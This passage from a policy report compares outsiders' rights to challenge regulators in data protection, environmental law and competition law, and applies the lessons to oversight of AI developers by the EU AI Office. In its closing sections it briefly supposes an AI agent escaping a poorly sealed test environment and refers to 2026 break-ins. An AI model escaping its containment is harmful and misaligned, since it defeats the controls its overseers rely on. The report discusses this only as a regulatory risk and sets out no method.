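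Companies can now challenge the EDPB in court too. WhatsApp had asked the EU courts to annul the EDPB decision behind its €225 million fine, but in 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case, reasoning that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in Ireland. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice reversed this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the EDPB's decision concerned WhatsApp directly because it left the DPC no choice but to find that WhatsApp had broken the law. The General Court now has to consider the merits for the first time, almost five years after the fine. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that, according to the DPC, many of its other uncollected fines depend on this case.

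In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), WhatsApp welcomed the ruling on behalf of "businesses and people" whom the EDPB decides against. The GDPR's preamble mentions complainants as possible challengers, but they also need to show individual concern, which is easy for the one company a decision names and difficult for one of its two billion users.

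### Complaints that cross a border

The same system of lead authorities weakens complainants' right to sue. If an Austrian complains in Vienna about Meta, the Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish authority and waits. Under Article 78, she must sue an authority in the courts of its own country. She can sue the Austrian authority at home, but it has little control over the case, or she can sue the Irish authority in Dublin, where a lawsuit is expensive. noyb's annual report describes "virtually no possibility to act against inactive" authorities in these cases.

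Authorities can also replace a complaint with an investigation of their own. In September 2025 noyb complained in Lithuania about Whitebridge AI, a company that sells reports on people's online reputations. The authority thought the problem might affect many people, so it opened its own inquiry and, as Lithuanian law requires, stopped examining the complaint. This may well be better for the public than a decision about one person. noyb can appeal once the authority reports the result, but until then it has no pending complaint whose delay it could challenge.

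The EU has tried to fix the delays with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), which will apply from 2 April 2027. It sets a common test for which cross-border complaints authorities must accept, and gives both complainants and firms a right to be heard. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, plus another year in complex cases. The European Commission's original proposal would have largely removed complainants from the procedure, according to noyb, but Parliament and the Council restored some of their rights. noyb expects the new rules to add complexity, as does EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025). If these deadlines had applied to the 2018 Google complaints, the DPC would have had to propose a decision by about 2021.

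### Why the right has not been enough

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a right to sue. British complainants have weaker rights than Irish ones, and the British regulator has imposed much smaller fines, but few of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Britain. American complainants have almost no rights against the FTC, yet in 2019 it obtained $5 billion from Facebook in a settlement, around 250 times what the DPC has collected in total. The FTC had a large legal staff, and Facebook preferred paying to going to trial. Belgium is a better test because outsiders gained a right to sue there in 2023, while complainants' rights in neighbouring countries did not change. Researchers could check whether the Belgian authority has since dismissed fewer cases.

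A right to sue could also have an effect without changing the number of fines. An official who knows a judge may read the file will perhaps investigate more carefully and write better reasons. SCHUFA changed its practice for everyone before the Court ruled.

Still, there are some reasons to expect little from this right. A complainant who wins usually gets a fresh decision, and after the Hesse ruling the authority can find a breach and still not impose a fine. A court order also doesn't give the authority more investigators. Complainants gain very little personally, and few will pay a lawyer thousands of euros to make an authority reconsider a cookie banner, so the right depends on organisations like noyb, which chooses cases it expects to win. An authority can therefore expect a lawsuit over almost every large fine but over very few of the complaints it shelves.

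noyb has not given up on suing authorities, and in 2025 it took several German ones to court over years of inactivity. But it now describes collective lawsuits against companies, on behalf of thousands or millions of users, as its main new approach to enforcement.

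## Environmental regulation: do wider rights improve decisions or delay them?

Outsiders have been able to take environmental regulators to court for more than 50 years, and in some countries they can also sue polluters. This record is much longer than the one in data protection, and it contains evidence for both sides. Outside pressure has made officials enforce pollution limits, but lawsuits have also delayed wind farms and railways for years.

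### Citizen suits

In 1970 Congress wrote a right to sue into the Clean Air Act, and most later American environmental laws allow similar cases, known as *citizen suits*. When Congress debated a citizen suit for the Clean Water Act of 1972, Senator Philip Hart complained that federal officials already had the legal means to stop a company polluting Lake Superior but had not used them. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, cites this as the thinking behind the act.

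Suppose a factory's permit lets it release 10 kilograms of copper a month into a river, and it reports releasing 15. An angler who fishes there can write to the factory, the state and the EPA, wait 60 days and then sue the factory, unless the government is already prosecuting it. If she wins, the judge can order the factory to comply and fine it. The fine goes to the US Treasury, but the factory has to pay her lawyers. *Lujan* requires her to show a personal injury, though no longer being able to enjoy the river is usually enough.

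A citizen can sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, such as meeting a deadline for updating a pollution standard, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* she can't make it prosecute a polluting factory.

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that only 18% of environmental citizen suits over 16 years were against private parties rather than the government, and that most suits challenged major policies. Such lawsuits can determine what an agency works on. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 9 of the 32 major rules the EPA had issued in about five years followed settlements of lawsuits over missed deadlines. The settlements set dates and left the content of the rules to the EPA, but staff rushing to meet one deadline have less time for other work.

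Congress expected ordinary people to sue polluters, but organised groups bring most of the suits. Gardner analysed 60-day notices of intent to sue under the Clean Water Act from 2003 to 2012 and found that groups that sent at least 50 accounted for more than a third of the total. These groups were also less likely to act where the EPA had done little enforcement, even though citizen suits are meant to correct that neglect. This is probably because they rely on violations the EPA has already documented. Lawyers' fees matter too. *A Cottage Industry* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a business model in California in which a few groups and even fewer law firms repeatedly sue industrial sites over polluted rainwater and recover their fees.

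Citizen suits might also encourage officials to do less. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) tested this, using differences between courts to separate the effect of the lawsuits from the effect of whatever had prompted them. It found that private lawsuits led regulators to monitor polluters more but penalise them significantly less. This may have been a sensible division of labour, since officials who know that a citizen is suing one factory can penalise another. An earlier model, in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), showed that a regulator would rely more on citizens as the penalties from their lawsuits rose.

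This finding applies more to private lawsuits against AI developers than to appeals against an AI regulator. An official can leave enforcement to a private plaintiff who sues a polluter and may get it fined, but has nobody to leave it to when the plaintiff sues the official for failing to act.

### The Aarhus Convention

European governments took a different approach in the Aarhus Convention, a treaty they signed in the Danish city of that name in 1998. It has nearly 50 parties, including the EU and the United Kingdom. Article 9 provides for three kinds of challenge:

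- to a refusal to release environmental information
- to a decision to permit a large project, such as a power station or a motorway
- to acts or omissions by companies or public authorities that break national environmental law.

Under the convention, an environmental group that meets national requirements counts as having enough of an interest to sue over large projects. Unlike an American group, it doesn't have to show that one of its members would be harmed. This right is narrower than the one Sax wanted for everybody. In the third category, each country may set its own conditions, and some have used them to keep groups out. The convention also requires that going to court not be prohibitively expensive. In England and Wales, an individual who loses such a case normally pays at most £5,000 of the other side's costs, and a group at most £10,000.

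One case under Article 9 closely resembles a challenge to an AI regulator that has cleared an unsafe model. In 2016 Germany's motor vehicle authority approved new software for some Volkswagen diesel cars. With this software, one of the systems for reducing toxic exhaust gases ran at full strength only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C, although Germany's average is about 10 °C. Volkswagen had no reason to appeal. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, objected, but German law let groups challenge permits for building projects but not approvals of products. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the group must be able to sue, and three months later a court in Schleswig ruled in its favour. By then the cars had been on the road with the approved software for more than six years.

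### Asking the Commission to reconsider

The convention also binds the EU's own institutions, where groups run into the Plaumann test. Since 2007 the EU has offered them a way around it called *internal review*. Suppose the Commission extends the approval of a pesticide and a group thinks this breaks environmental law. The procedure works as follows:

1. The group asks the Commission to reconsider, and gives facts or legal arguments that raise serious doubts about the decision.
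2. The Commission examines the request and sends a reasoned reply.
3. If the reply is a refusal, the group can ask the EU courts to annul it. The Commission addressed the reply to the group, so the group doesn't have to show individual concern.

At first a group could use this procedure only against decisions about a particular product or company, and the Commission rejected the vast majority of requests. In 2017 the committee that monitors the convention found that the EU was breaking it, and in 2021 the EU opened the procedure to almost any non-legislative act with legal effects outside the institution. Members of the public can also use it if they are directly affected or if 4,000 people from at least five countries support their request.

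Dukarm reports in *The ‘Aarhus Action for Annulment’ or ‘Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?’* that the Commission had received 127 requests by 18 February 2026. Of these, 79 came after the 2021 change, or about 18 a year compared with three a year before. The Commission has rejected all 22 of the later requests that concerned climate policy, though it considered the substance of eight.

The courts can annul only the reply, not the original decision, but Dukarm doesn't think this narrow remit is the main obstacle. Where a decision involved complex assessments, groups must show a "manifest error", which means making the Commission's view of the facts look implausible. In two climate cases that reached judgment, none of the groups' arguments met that standard. But governments that sue the Commission directly face the same standard, and Austria lost a similar case against a related measure.

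Groups have had more success outside climate policy. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for the law charity ClientEarth after the European Investment Bank refused to review its decision to finance a power station in Spain. In November 2025 the General Court ruled for groups that had objected when the Commission repeatedly extended expiring pesticide approvals because its safety reviews were late. It held that the Commission can't extend them automatically. As in the Volkswagen case, delay had kept a suspect product on the market.

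The procedure excludes much of the Commission's enforcement work. Groups can't use it in competition cases or to contest a decision not to take a government to court for breaking EU law. It therefore does little for an outsider who wants the Commission to punish somebody.

### An experiment with complaints in China

The best evidence that outside pressure changes enforcement comes from China. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationwide experiment on 24,620 plants that produced more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Sensors at each plant published its emissions every hour, so local officials could already see every violation. Even so, a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019.

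The experiment ran from May to December 2020. The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. If a plant in the first group broke a limit, nobody in the experiment took any action. If a plant in the second group did, a volunteer complained privately, by messaging or phoning the local regulator or by phoning the plant. For the third group, a volunteer posted nearly the same complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator. Volunteers made 2,941 complaints in all.

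In the 2022 working paper, Buntaine and colleagues report that on an average day about 94 of every 10,000 plants in the first group broke a limit. Private complaints cut that to about 71, and public ones to about 36. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12%. Almost all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment.

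The volunteers told officials nothing new, so publicity probably explains why the two kinds of complaint had different effects. The researchers tested this by paying a company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the posts. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to those posts and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Local officials had told the researchers that they worried about unrest over pollution, which had led to several directors losing their jobs.

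The experiment also tested whether complaints merely move a regulator's attention from one firm to another. The researchers put 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. If officials had neglected the remaining plants, those plants should have done worse where there were more complaints. They did no worse, and possibly a little better. This is good evidence that outsiders can do more than shift enforcement between firms, at least with complaints that take an official an afternoon to deal with.

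The experiment tested complaints, not lawsuits, so it is better evidence that officials fear embarrassment than that they fear judges. Two features of the setting also made success easier than it would be with AI. Most of the plants already had the equipment to comply and were switching it off to save energy, so they could fix a violation almost at once. The sensors also showed that a plant was breaking the law, whereas no public meter shows whether an AI developer has sealed its test environment. An official can safely ignore a post whose accusation nobody can check.

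### How often German groups win

Germany recognises 399 environmental associations, which can sue over permits without showing harm to their members. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, they can also sue to make an authority carry out the supervision that environmental law requires. Critics of AI enforcement want a similar right.

*Wissenschaftliche Unterstützung des Rechtsschutzes in Umweltangelegenheiten in der 20. Legislaturperiode* (Zschiesche and Schneider, 2025), a study the agency commissioned, collected all the court decisions on associations' lawsuits from 2021 to 2023, covering 208 cases. Excluding cases still open, the associations won 44% outright and another 7% in part. Claimants in the administrative courts as a whole win about 12% of the time.

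The associations' high success rate suggests that they do not flood the courts with weak cases. Only 34 of the 399 sued, and officials told the researchers that associations brought more expertise to their cases than private claimants did. The success rate may even mean that they sue too rarely, since a group that goes to court only when it expects to win will leave many doubtful decisions unchallenged.

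However, success rates vary widely by type of case. In provisional figures for the same period, Schmidt (2024) counted wins in 10 of 12 cases about local development plans, but in only 2 of 10 about roads and 3 of 15 about wind turbines. So the associations do much worse in the road and wind turbine cases that politicians complain about, although 5 wins out of 25, or 20%, is still better than 12%. The number of lawsuits also varies between associations. One Bavarian association brought 31, and the study attributes a surge of cases about hunting rules to a single group in that state.

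Germany also offers some evidence on whether wider rights cause delay. Until 2015, groups could not raise an objection in court unless they had raised it during the planning process. The Court of Justice then struck down that rule, and critics feared that groups would save their objections for the judge. Zschiesche and Schneider found that first-instance cases about roads and railways did not take longer afterwards. In 43 of the 51 cases with enough information to tell, the group had taken part in the planning process. Lawsuits became more common after a 2017 law let groups challenge more kinds of decision, rising from 35 a year in 2013–2016 to 69 a year in 2021–2023. But most cases under the new provisions concerned permits, and few groups seem to have used the right to demand supervision, perhaps because a failure to inspect leaves no document to scrutinize.

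### Lawsuits over American environmental reviews

Critics of wide standing usually point to the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. It doesn't forbid them to approve a harmful one, so a project's opponents argue in court that the study overlooked something.

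The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permits, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Non-profit groups brought 72% of them, and ten organisations accounted for over a third of those. Agencies won about 80% of all the cases. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. A lawsuit doesn't stop construction unless a judge orders a halt, so some of these projects went ahead in the meantime, but lenders often wait for the outcome.

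Defenders of the law reply that lawsuits are rare. John Ruple and Kayla Race calculated in 2020 that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court. But most decisions concern minor matters such as repairing a trail, so lawsuits can be rare overall and still common for large projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full environmental study between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% faced lawsuits. The rate for solar power was nearly two thirds, the highest of any sector. People who sue to protect the environment therefore often delay projects that would help it, and some plaintiffs mainly want to protect a scenic view.

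The threat of lawsuits can also delay projects that nobody sues over, because officials who expect a lawsuit have a reason to study every conceivable effect. Full environmental studies took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and the final documents ran to more than 600 pages. Some of that work surely improved the projects, but nobody has measured how much of it did. This threat makes environmental officials slower to approve projects, much as it made the AI official in the earlier model slower to impose a fine.

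A simple calculation shows when such delays are worthwhile. Suppose a lawsuit delays every project it challenges by the same time, and one challenged project in five is harmful. Each year of delay prevents the damage from one project and loses the benefits of four. It pays only if the harmful project does more than four times as much damage in a year as a useful one does good. That could easily be true of a leaking chemical plant, but it's unlikely for a solar farm. (The agencies' 80% success rate doesn't tell us how many projects are harmful, because a court can find a flawed study of a good project or an adequate study of a bad one.)

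### Governments narrow the right to sue

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. After a study of about 3,600 pages, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and an appeals court set the approval aside because the study had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

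All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects it didn't regulate, and that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what their studies include. He wrote that the law's purpose is "to inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it". A flawed study need not cancel an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused after a better one. The ruling didn't change who may sue, but it made the lawsuits harder to win, which may deter plaintiffs who only wanted delay, along with some who had found a serious mistake.

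European governments have been moving the same way:

- **Germany:** On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag limited associations' right to sue in order to speed up infrastructure projects, as dpa-AFX's *Bundestag erschwert Klagen von Umweltverbänden* (2026) reports.
- **Ireland:** The Planning and Development Act 2024 tightened the conditions for judicial review of planning decisions and provided for a scale of fees to limit what challengers' lawyers can recover.
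- **United Kingdom:** The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 reduced the number of attempts that opponents of major projects get to obtain a hearing. If a High Court judge finds a case totally without merit, they can no longer ask the Court of Appeal to reconsider. The government had complained that 58% of decisions on major infrastructure ended up in court.

Germany's law began partly as an attempt to widen access. The government's bill was meant to implement the Volkswagen judgment and respond to a finding that Germany was breaking the Aarhus Convention. German law recognised only associations that gave their members a vote, which shut out foundations such as WWF Germany. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted this kind of condition to stop groups from losing touch with the public. The convention's monitoring committee found that the German requirement unlawfully excluded genuine environmental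 groups.

The British reform seems the best designed, because it removes hopeless cases quickly and leaves good ones alone. But lawsuits may not be the main cause of delay. Zschiesche and Schneider interviewed 30 judges, officials, lawyers, developers and campaigners, and more than two thirds doubted that Germany's recent laws to speed up projects had worked in general. The remedy the interviewees named most often was more money and staff for the planning authorities and the courts.

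### Which delays resemble those in AI?

A lawsuit against a wind farm usually delays it, but suing the AI Office for dropping a case would not delay a model already on sale. The table compares what happens while different kinds of case are in court.

| Lawsuit | What happens while the court decides | Who gains from a slow court |
|---|---|---|
| A group challenges a permit for a wind farm | Lenders often wait, so construction may stop | Opponents of the wind farm |
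| A group challenges the approval of software in cars already on the road | The cars keep running | The manufacturer |
| An outsider challenges the AI Office's decision to close a case | The model stays on sale | The developer |
| A developer challenges an order restricting its model | The order stands unless a judge suspends it | Those who wanted the restriction, or the developer if a judge suspends it |
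| An outsider challenges a safety clearance that a model needs before release (not required in the EU) | The release goes ahead unless a judge blocks it | The developer, or the outsider if a judge blocks it |

The American experience with delay is therefore a weak argument against letting outsiders contest an AI regulator's inaction. Such a case would take up the regulator's staff time and leave the developer uncertain, but it would not keep a useful model from anyone. The argument is much stronger for the last row. If California adopts the testing that Newsom has proposed and makes release depend on passing, opponents could try to hold up each new model in court. Some of those models would help doctors find tumours, and delaying them would hurt patients much as blocking a solar farm hurts electricity customers.

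Courts would also have to work much faster than they do in environmental cases. A railway lasts for decades, so a ruling four years after the approval still matters. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then, so the ruling would only guide later cases. But replacing a model doesn't end its use if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone can copy and run it and the developer can't recall the copies. A challenge to such a release is useful only if a judge can stop it beforehand, so the judge would have to weigh a few weeks' delay to a useful model against a mistake that nobody could undo.

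## Competition law: who uses outsiders' appeal rights?

In competition law, which forbids price-fixing and stops powerful firms from shutting others out, the outsiders who go to court are nearly always businesses, whereas environmental groups usually sue without a financial stake in the result. Competition cases help to show whether a wide right of appeal would protect the people at risk from AI or mainly help companies attack their competitors.

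The United Kingdom gives outsiders unusually strong rights. Under section 47 of the Competition Act 1998, anyone with a "sufficient interest" in a decision, or anyone representing such people, can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Rodger and Brook note in *Beyond ECN+ Directive* that consumers and consumer groups can qualify. They can contest a finding that a firm did not break the law, and the tribunal may replace it with a finding that the firm did.

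Suppose the only flour mill in a region refuses to supply a bakery, and the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, clears the mill. The bakery can ask the tribunal to overrule the CMA and find that the mill broke competition law, though the appeal doesn't suspend the CMA's decision. If the CMA accepts commitments from the mill instead of clearing it, the bakery can only seek judicial review. Nobody has a comparable right of appeal when the AI Office clears a developer.

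### An internet provider, a dairy and a funeral director

Freeserve, one of Britain's largest internet providers, sold broadband over lines it rented from BT, the former state telephone monopoly. BT also owned a competing provider, BT Openworld. In March 2002 Freeserve complained that BT was abusing its position to favour Openworld, partly by subsidising its prices. The telecoms regulator, Oftel, rejected all four parts of the complaint within eight weeks. In *Freeserve.com PLC v Director General of Telecommunications* (2003), the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld Oftel on three parts but set aside its decision on pricing because Oftel had not explained its reasoning properly.

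The case shows what a rival can contribute. Openworld was waiving its set-up charges, which Oftel dismissed as a three-month offer in a decision sent at 4:57 pm on 21 May. By 5:36 pm BT had told the case officer that it was extending the offer, but Oftel didn't reopen the case. Freeserve had evidence that its own registrations had fallen sharply when it didn't match the extension, which Oftel would have struggled to get from anyone else.

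Oftel investigated the pricing again and reached the same conclusion with fuller reasons (MarkJ, *Oftel Confirm BTO NOT Anti-Competitive*, 2003). Freeserve, by then called Wanadoo, appealed again. Oftel's successor, Ofcom, twice sent BT formal objections to its prices but decided in November 2010 that BT had not abused its position. Wanadoo's successor withdrew the appeal more than eight years after the original complaint (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Wanadoo UK PLC v Office of Communications*, 2010). Freeserve may have gained more outside the tribunal. SCL's *Freeserve Forces OFTEL to Reassess BT Broadband Pricing* (2003) reports that BT cut its wholesale price a month after the first ruling, presumably to prevent action by Oftel.

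Claymore, a dairy in the Scottish Highlands, had about 6% of Scotland's fresh milk market. It accused Robert Wiseman Dairies, which had at least 74%, of selling below cost to take its customers. One chain of shops that switched to Wiseman had provided 30% of Claymore's business. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, found insufficient evidence in 2002. In *Claymore Dairies Limited v Office of Fair Trading* (2005), the Competition Appeal Tribunal set that decision aside because the OFT had not investigated properly. For example, Wiseman had offered a buyer for several groups of shops a "loyalty" payment for making Wiseman its only milk supplier, and the OFT never approached the buyer. But by then the events were more than six years old, so the tribunal did not make the OFT look again, and the OFT never found that Wiseman had abused its position.

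Claymore's majority owner, Express Dairies, had a larger turnover than Wiseman and covered Claymore's losses during the dispute. Claymore's own witness said that until 1998 Claymore and Wiseman had agreed on prices for shared customers and respected each other's territories. So Claymore started complaining about Wiseman only after a private arrangement between them broke down.

Express also complained that several Scottish dairies had fixed prices. The OFT closed that case in 2002, reopened it in 2003 and provisionally accused six dairies in 2006. It dropped the case in 2008 because the evidence no longer supported the accusation, according to the OFT's *Scottish dairies*. Just Food's *Dairies anger as competition investigation closed* reports that the six were left with large legal bills.

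The third challenger, JJ Burgess & Sons, was a funeral director in Hertfordshire. Its competitor W Austin & Sons owned the Harwood Park crematorium and refused to let Burgess use it. In June 2004 the OFT found no abuse. A year later the Competition Appeal Tribunal replaced that decision with its own finding that Austins had abused a dominant position, and the OFT agreed to pay Burgess's costs.

Burgess's interest matched that of bereaved families, who would have had less choice if Austins had driven it out of business. The match is less clear in the other two cases, because Freeserve and Claymore both complained that a competitor's prices were too low. Low prices harm customers only if the seller drives out its rivals and then raises prices. The tribunal took this risk seriously in Claymore's case, because without the Nairn dairy Wiseman would apparently have had an effective monopoly in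 the Highlands and Islands.

### Closing a case without deciding it

Section 47 covers decisions on whether a firm broke the law, so a regulator can try to prevent an appeal by not making such a decision. Oftel told Freeserve that it had not used its Competition Act powers and that its closing letter offered no opinion on whether BT had infringed the Act. The tribunal found that Oftel had in substance decided that BT had not broken the law, because it had considered the evidence, found nothing anti-competitive and closed the case. Rodger and Brook explain that even an informal message to a complainant can count as a decision if it says that there appears to be no breach.

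Under this rule, regulators can still avoid an appeal by closing a case without deciding whether anyone broke the law. The company Cityhook accused several firms of boycotting its system for bringing undersea cables ashore. The OFT dropped the case because it had other priorities, and in 2007 the tribunal reluctantly held that it could not hear an appeal, since the OFT had made no such decision. Cityhook could only seek judicial review, which it also lost.

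A British regulator therefore risks a merits appeal if it tells a complainant they are wrong, but faces a much weaker challenge if it says it is too busy to take the case. That is often true, and an AI Office with about 40 people working on safety could say it in almost any case. The FDA similarly avoided a ruling on its jurisdiction in *Heckler v. Chaney* by giving a second reason for its refusal.

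### Complaints to the European Commission

The European Commission can reject a competition complaint on the ground that other cases have priority. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained that BMW had refused to renew its contract. In 1992 the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, held that the Commission did not have to investigate. The Commission could weigh how much the alleged breach mattered to the EU market against the chance of proving it and the work involved, but it had to examine the complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it. Automec lost, partly because Italian courts could deal with the dispute.

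If the European Commission doesn't pursue a formal antitrust complaint, it must reject the complaint in a reasoned decision, which the complainant can challenge in court. *The European Commission's Handling of Non-priority Antitrust Complaints* describes this duty as the main external limit on the Commission's discretion. The AI Act doesn't require such a decision, even when downstream providers complain about models under Article 89(2).

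A right to reasons can help complainants. In 1994 the same court annulled the Commission's rejection of a complaint from two consumer organisations about limits on imports of Japanese cars into Britain. In 2022 it annulled another rejection because the Commission had not properly examined a Polish freight company's doubts about the independence of Poland's competition authority. After each ruling the Commission could no longer rely on the explanation it had given, though it did not have to find a breach.

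### Challenging a settlement

Outsiders can also challenge commitments. The best-known successful challenge came from Groupe Canal+, a French pay-television company that had bought exclusive rights to show Paramount's films in France. The Commission was investigating contracts that stopped broadcasters from serving viewers in other EU countries, and Paramount promised not to enforce such terms with any broadcaster. The Commission made the promise binding in 2016, even though this weakened the exclusivity Canal+ had paid for.

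In December 2020 the Court of Justice annulled the decision. It held that the Commission could not let Paramount's promise make Canal+'s contractual rights meaningless, and that leaving Canal+ to seek protection from national courts was not enough. The Commission later withdrew similar commitments it had accepted from other film studios and Sky.

The table compares this case with four other challenges to commitments. They are not a complete list.

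| Outsider | Whose commitments | What the outsider wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alrosa, a Russian diamond producer | De Beers, which promised to stop buying from it | To keep selling to De Beers | Won in 2007, lost on appeal in 2010 |
| Skyscanner, a travel comparison site | Two booking sites and a hotel group | Freedom to advertise hotel discounts | Won in the UK in 2014; the CMA closed the case in 2015 |
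| Morningstar, a financial data company | Thomson Reuters, its competitor | Terms that also helped competitors | Lost in 2016 |
| Canal+ | Paramount, its supplier | To keep its exclusive rights | Won in 2020 |
| PGNiG, a Polish gas company | Gazprom, its supplier | Stricter terms | Lost in the General Court in 2022 |

All five were businesses. In the EU cases, the companies that wanted stricter commitments lost, and the only company to win a lasting victory wanted the Commission to interfere less. This is partly because of how the courts review settlements. In Alrosa's case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission only has to check that the commitments meet its concerns and that the firm hasn't offered a less burdensome alternative that would meet them equally well. Under this test, courts can reject commitments that go too far, but can rarely reject ones that are merely weaker than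 they could be.

The same would probably happen with commitments accepted by the AI Office. Suppose a developer settles a case by promising to remove its model's ability to find software flaws. A security company whose product depends on that ability could cite Canal+. But many suppliers' contracts let them change a model at will, which would leave the company with fewer contractual rights to defend. A hospital that thought the promise too weak would first have to pass the Plaumann test and then face the lenient standard of review from Alrosa's case. For AI systems, Article 75b at least lets someone ask the Office to reopen a settlement.

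### Challenging a merger

Clearing a merger is a little like clearing a model for release, because the business goes ahead while a court considers any challenge. In 2004 the European Commission allowed Sony and Bertelsmann to combine their record companies. Impala, an association of independent record labels, sued, and in July 2006 the General Court annulled the clearance because the Commission's reasoning and evidence did not support it.

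The Commission investigated again and cleared the merger a second time in October 2007. The next year the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling because it contained legal errors. Sony bought out Bertelsmann's half the same year. Impala's members had forced the Commission to investigate more thoroughly, but the merged company had operated throughout.

### How often outsiders win

Any European count will miss some cases, because many EU countries don't publish all their competition judgments (Brook and Rodger 2024, *Comparative report*). The early British record is easier to follow. Rodger and Brook's history of the tribunal's first years includes five appeals by outsiders: Freeserve, Claymore, a group of insurance brokers, a care-home company and a telecoms company. Burgess is a sixth, and the tribunal overturned at least part of the regulator's decision in all six.

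Only the insurance brokers and Burgess obtained a finding that someone had broken the law, and in both cases the tribunal made that finding itself instead of sending the matter back. A water company, Albion Water, succeeded in the same way in 2008. This suggests that a court's power to decide the case matters more to an outsider than the right to bring it, although six cases are too few to be sure. The sample also leaves out companies such as Cityhook, which could not get an appeal heard.

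The appeals don't seem to have made British regulators bold. Rodger and Brook count six decisions in 19 years that found an abuse of market power. They suggest that the tribunal's close scrutiny may have had a "dampening effect", because officials became wary of having their decisions reviewed. Firms were appealing against fines at the same time, so it isn't clear which appeals had this effect, if any did. But officials who have to write a long, defensible decision whether they fine a company or clear it have a good reason not to open a case.

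There is also little sign that outsiders' appeal rights lead to many lawsuits. Since 2023, competitors and other interested parties have been able to challenge British government subsidies in the tribunal. Hamilton and Padley (2025), in *Challenging regulatory decisions*, found only one judgment on such challenges by March 2025, in which a waste company lost to a council that competed with it for business customers.

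### The American filter

American courts won't make an antitrust agency bring a case, so rivals sue the company instead. They can win three times their losses, which gives them a strong reason to call ordinary competition illegal. The Supreme Court dealt with this incentive in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that couldn't pay their debts to it. Competing centres argued that this broke merger law. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, before tripling, for the extra profits they would have made if the failing centres had closed.

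The Court unanimously rejected the award. Even if the takeovers were illegal, the plaintiffs were complaining about increased competition. A plaintiff has to show *antitrust injury*, meaning harm that the law exists to prevent and that results from whatever makes the conduct illegal. In 1986 the Court applied the same rule to a meat company that tried to block a merger between two larger competitors, holding that a company can't stop a merger merely because it fears lower prices.

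This filter depends on the harm, not the plaintiff's motives. Burgess would probably pass, since Austins had shut it out of a crematorium it needed. Claymore would pass if it proved that Wiseman was selling below cost to drive it out, and fail if Wiseman was just more efficient.

### Would AI companies make good challengers?

A rival AI developer has the money, experts and market knowledge to contest a bad decision. But it will sue over breaches that lose it customers, and those may not be the most dangerous ones. Suppose a competitor skips safety tests and releases a model two months early, earning €100 million a month. If a quarter of that revenue would otherwise have gone to the rival, the rival loses €50 million, far more than a lawsuit costs. If the competitor instead saves €5 million by not sealing its test environment properly, the rival loses almost nothing, although an AI agent that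 escaped might do more damage than the untested model.

The table shows how strongly each kind of company would want to challenge four possible decisions by the AI Office.

| Decision | Rival developer | Firm that builds on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a launch with unfinished safety tests | Strongly, because it loses customers | Hardly, because it gets the new model sooner |
| Ignoring a leaky test environment | Hardly, especially if its own is no better | Hardly, unless an agent attacks it |
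| Ignoring missing technical documentation | Hardly | Strongly, because it needs the documents |
| Accepting a promise to remove a risky ability | Either way: it may gain customers but fear the same terms | Strongly, to get the ability back |

Neither company has much reason to contest the second decision, the one that most resembles the summer 2026 break-ins. Companies with similar weaknesses may even reach an unspoken truce. Claymore and Wiseman are said to have openly agreed to one before 1998.

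A company could also sue to obtain a competitor's secrets. The published judgment in Claymore's case omits some of Wiseman's figures, and an AI Office file might describe how a developer trains and protects its models. Courts can limit this risk by showing sensitive documents only to outside lawyers and experts.

A firm that builds on someone else's model may, like Freeserve or Burgess, depend on a supplier that is also its competitor. For example, it might sell a coding assistant that runs on a developer's model while the developer sells its own assistant. The firm will notice quickly if the developer withholds documents or gives its own product better access. But a complaint about access is usually a competition matter, and the firm might describe it as a safety problem because the AI Office is the regulator willing to consider it.

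A strict version of the American filter would exclude most rival developers, because safety rules exist to prevent accidents, not to protect sales. Those rivals are the best-informed challengers to a rushed launch. A looser version would allow a challenge if the regulator's alleged mistake made an accident more likely, whatever the challenger's own loss. A rival could then object that a competitor skipped safety tests, but not that its prices were low.

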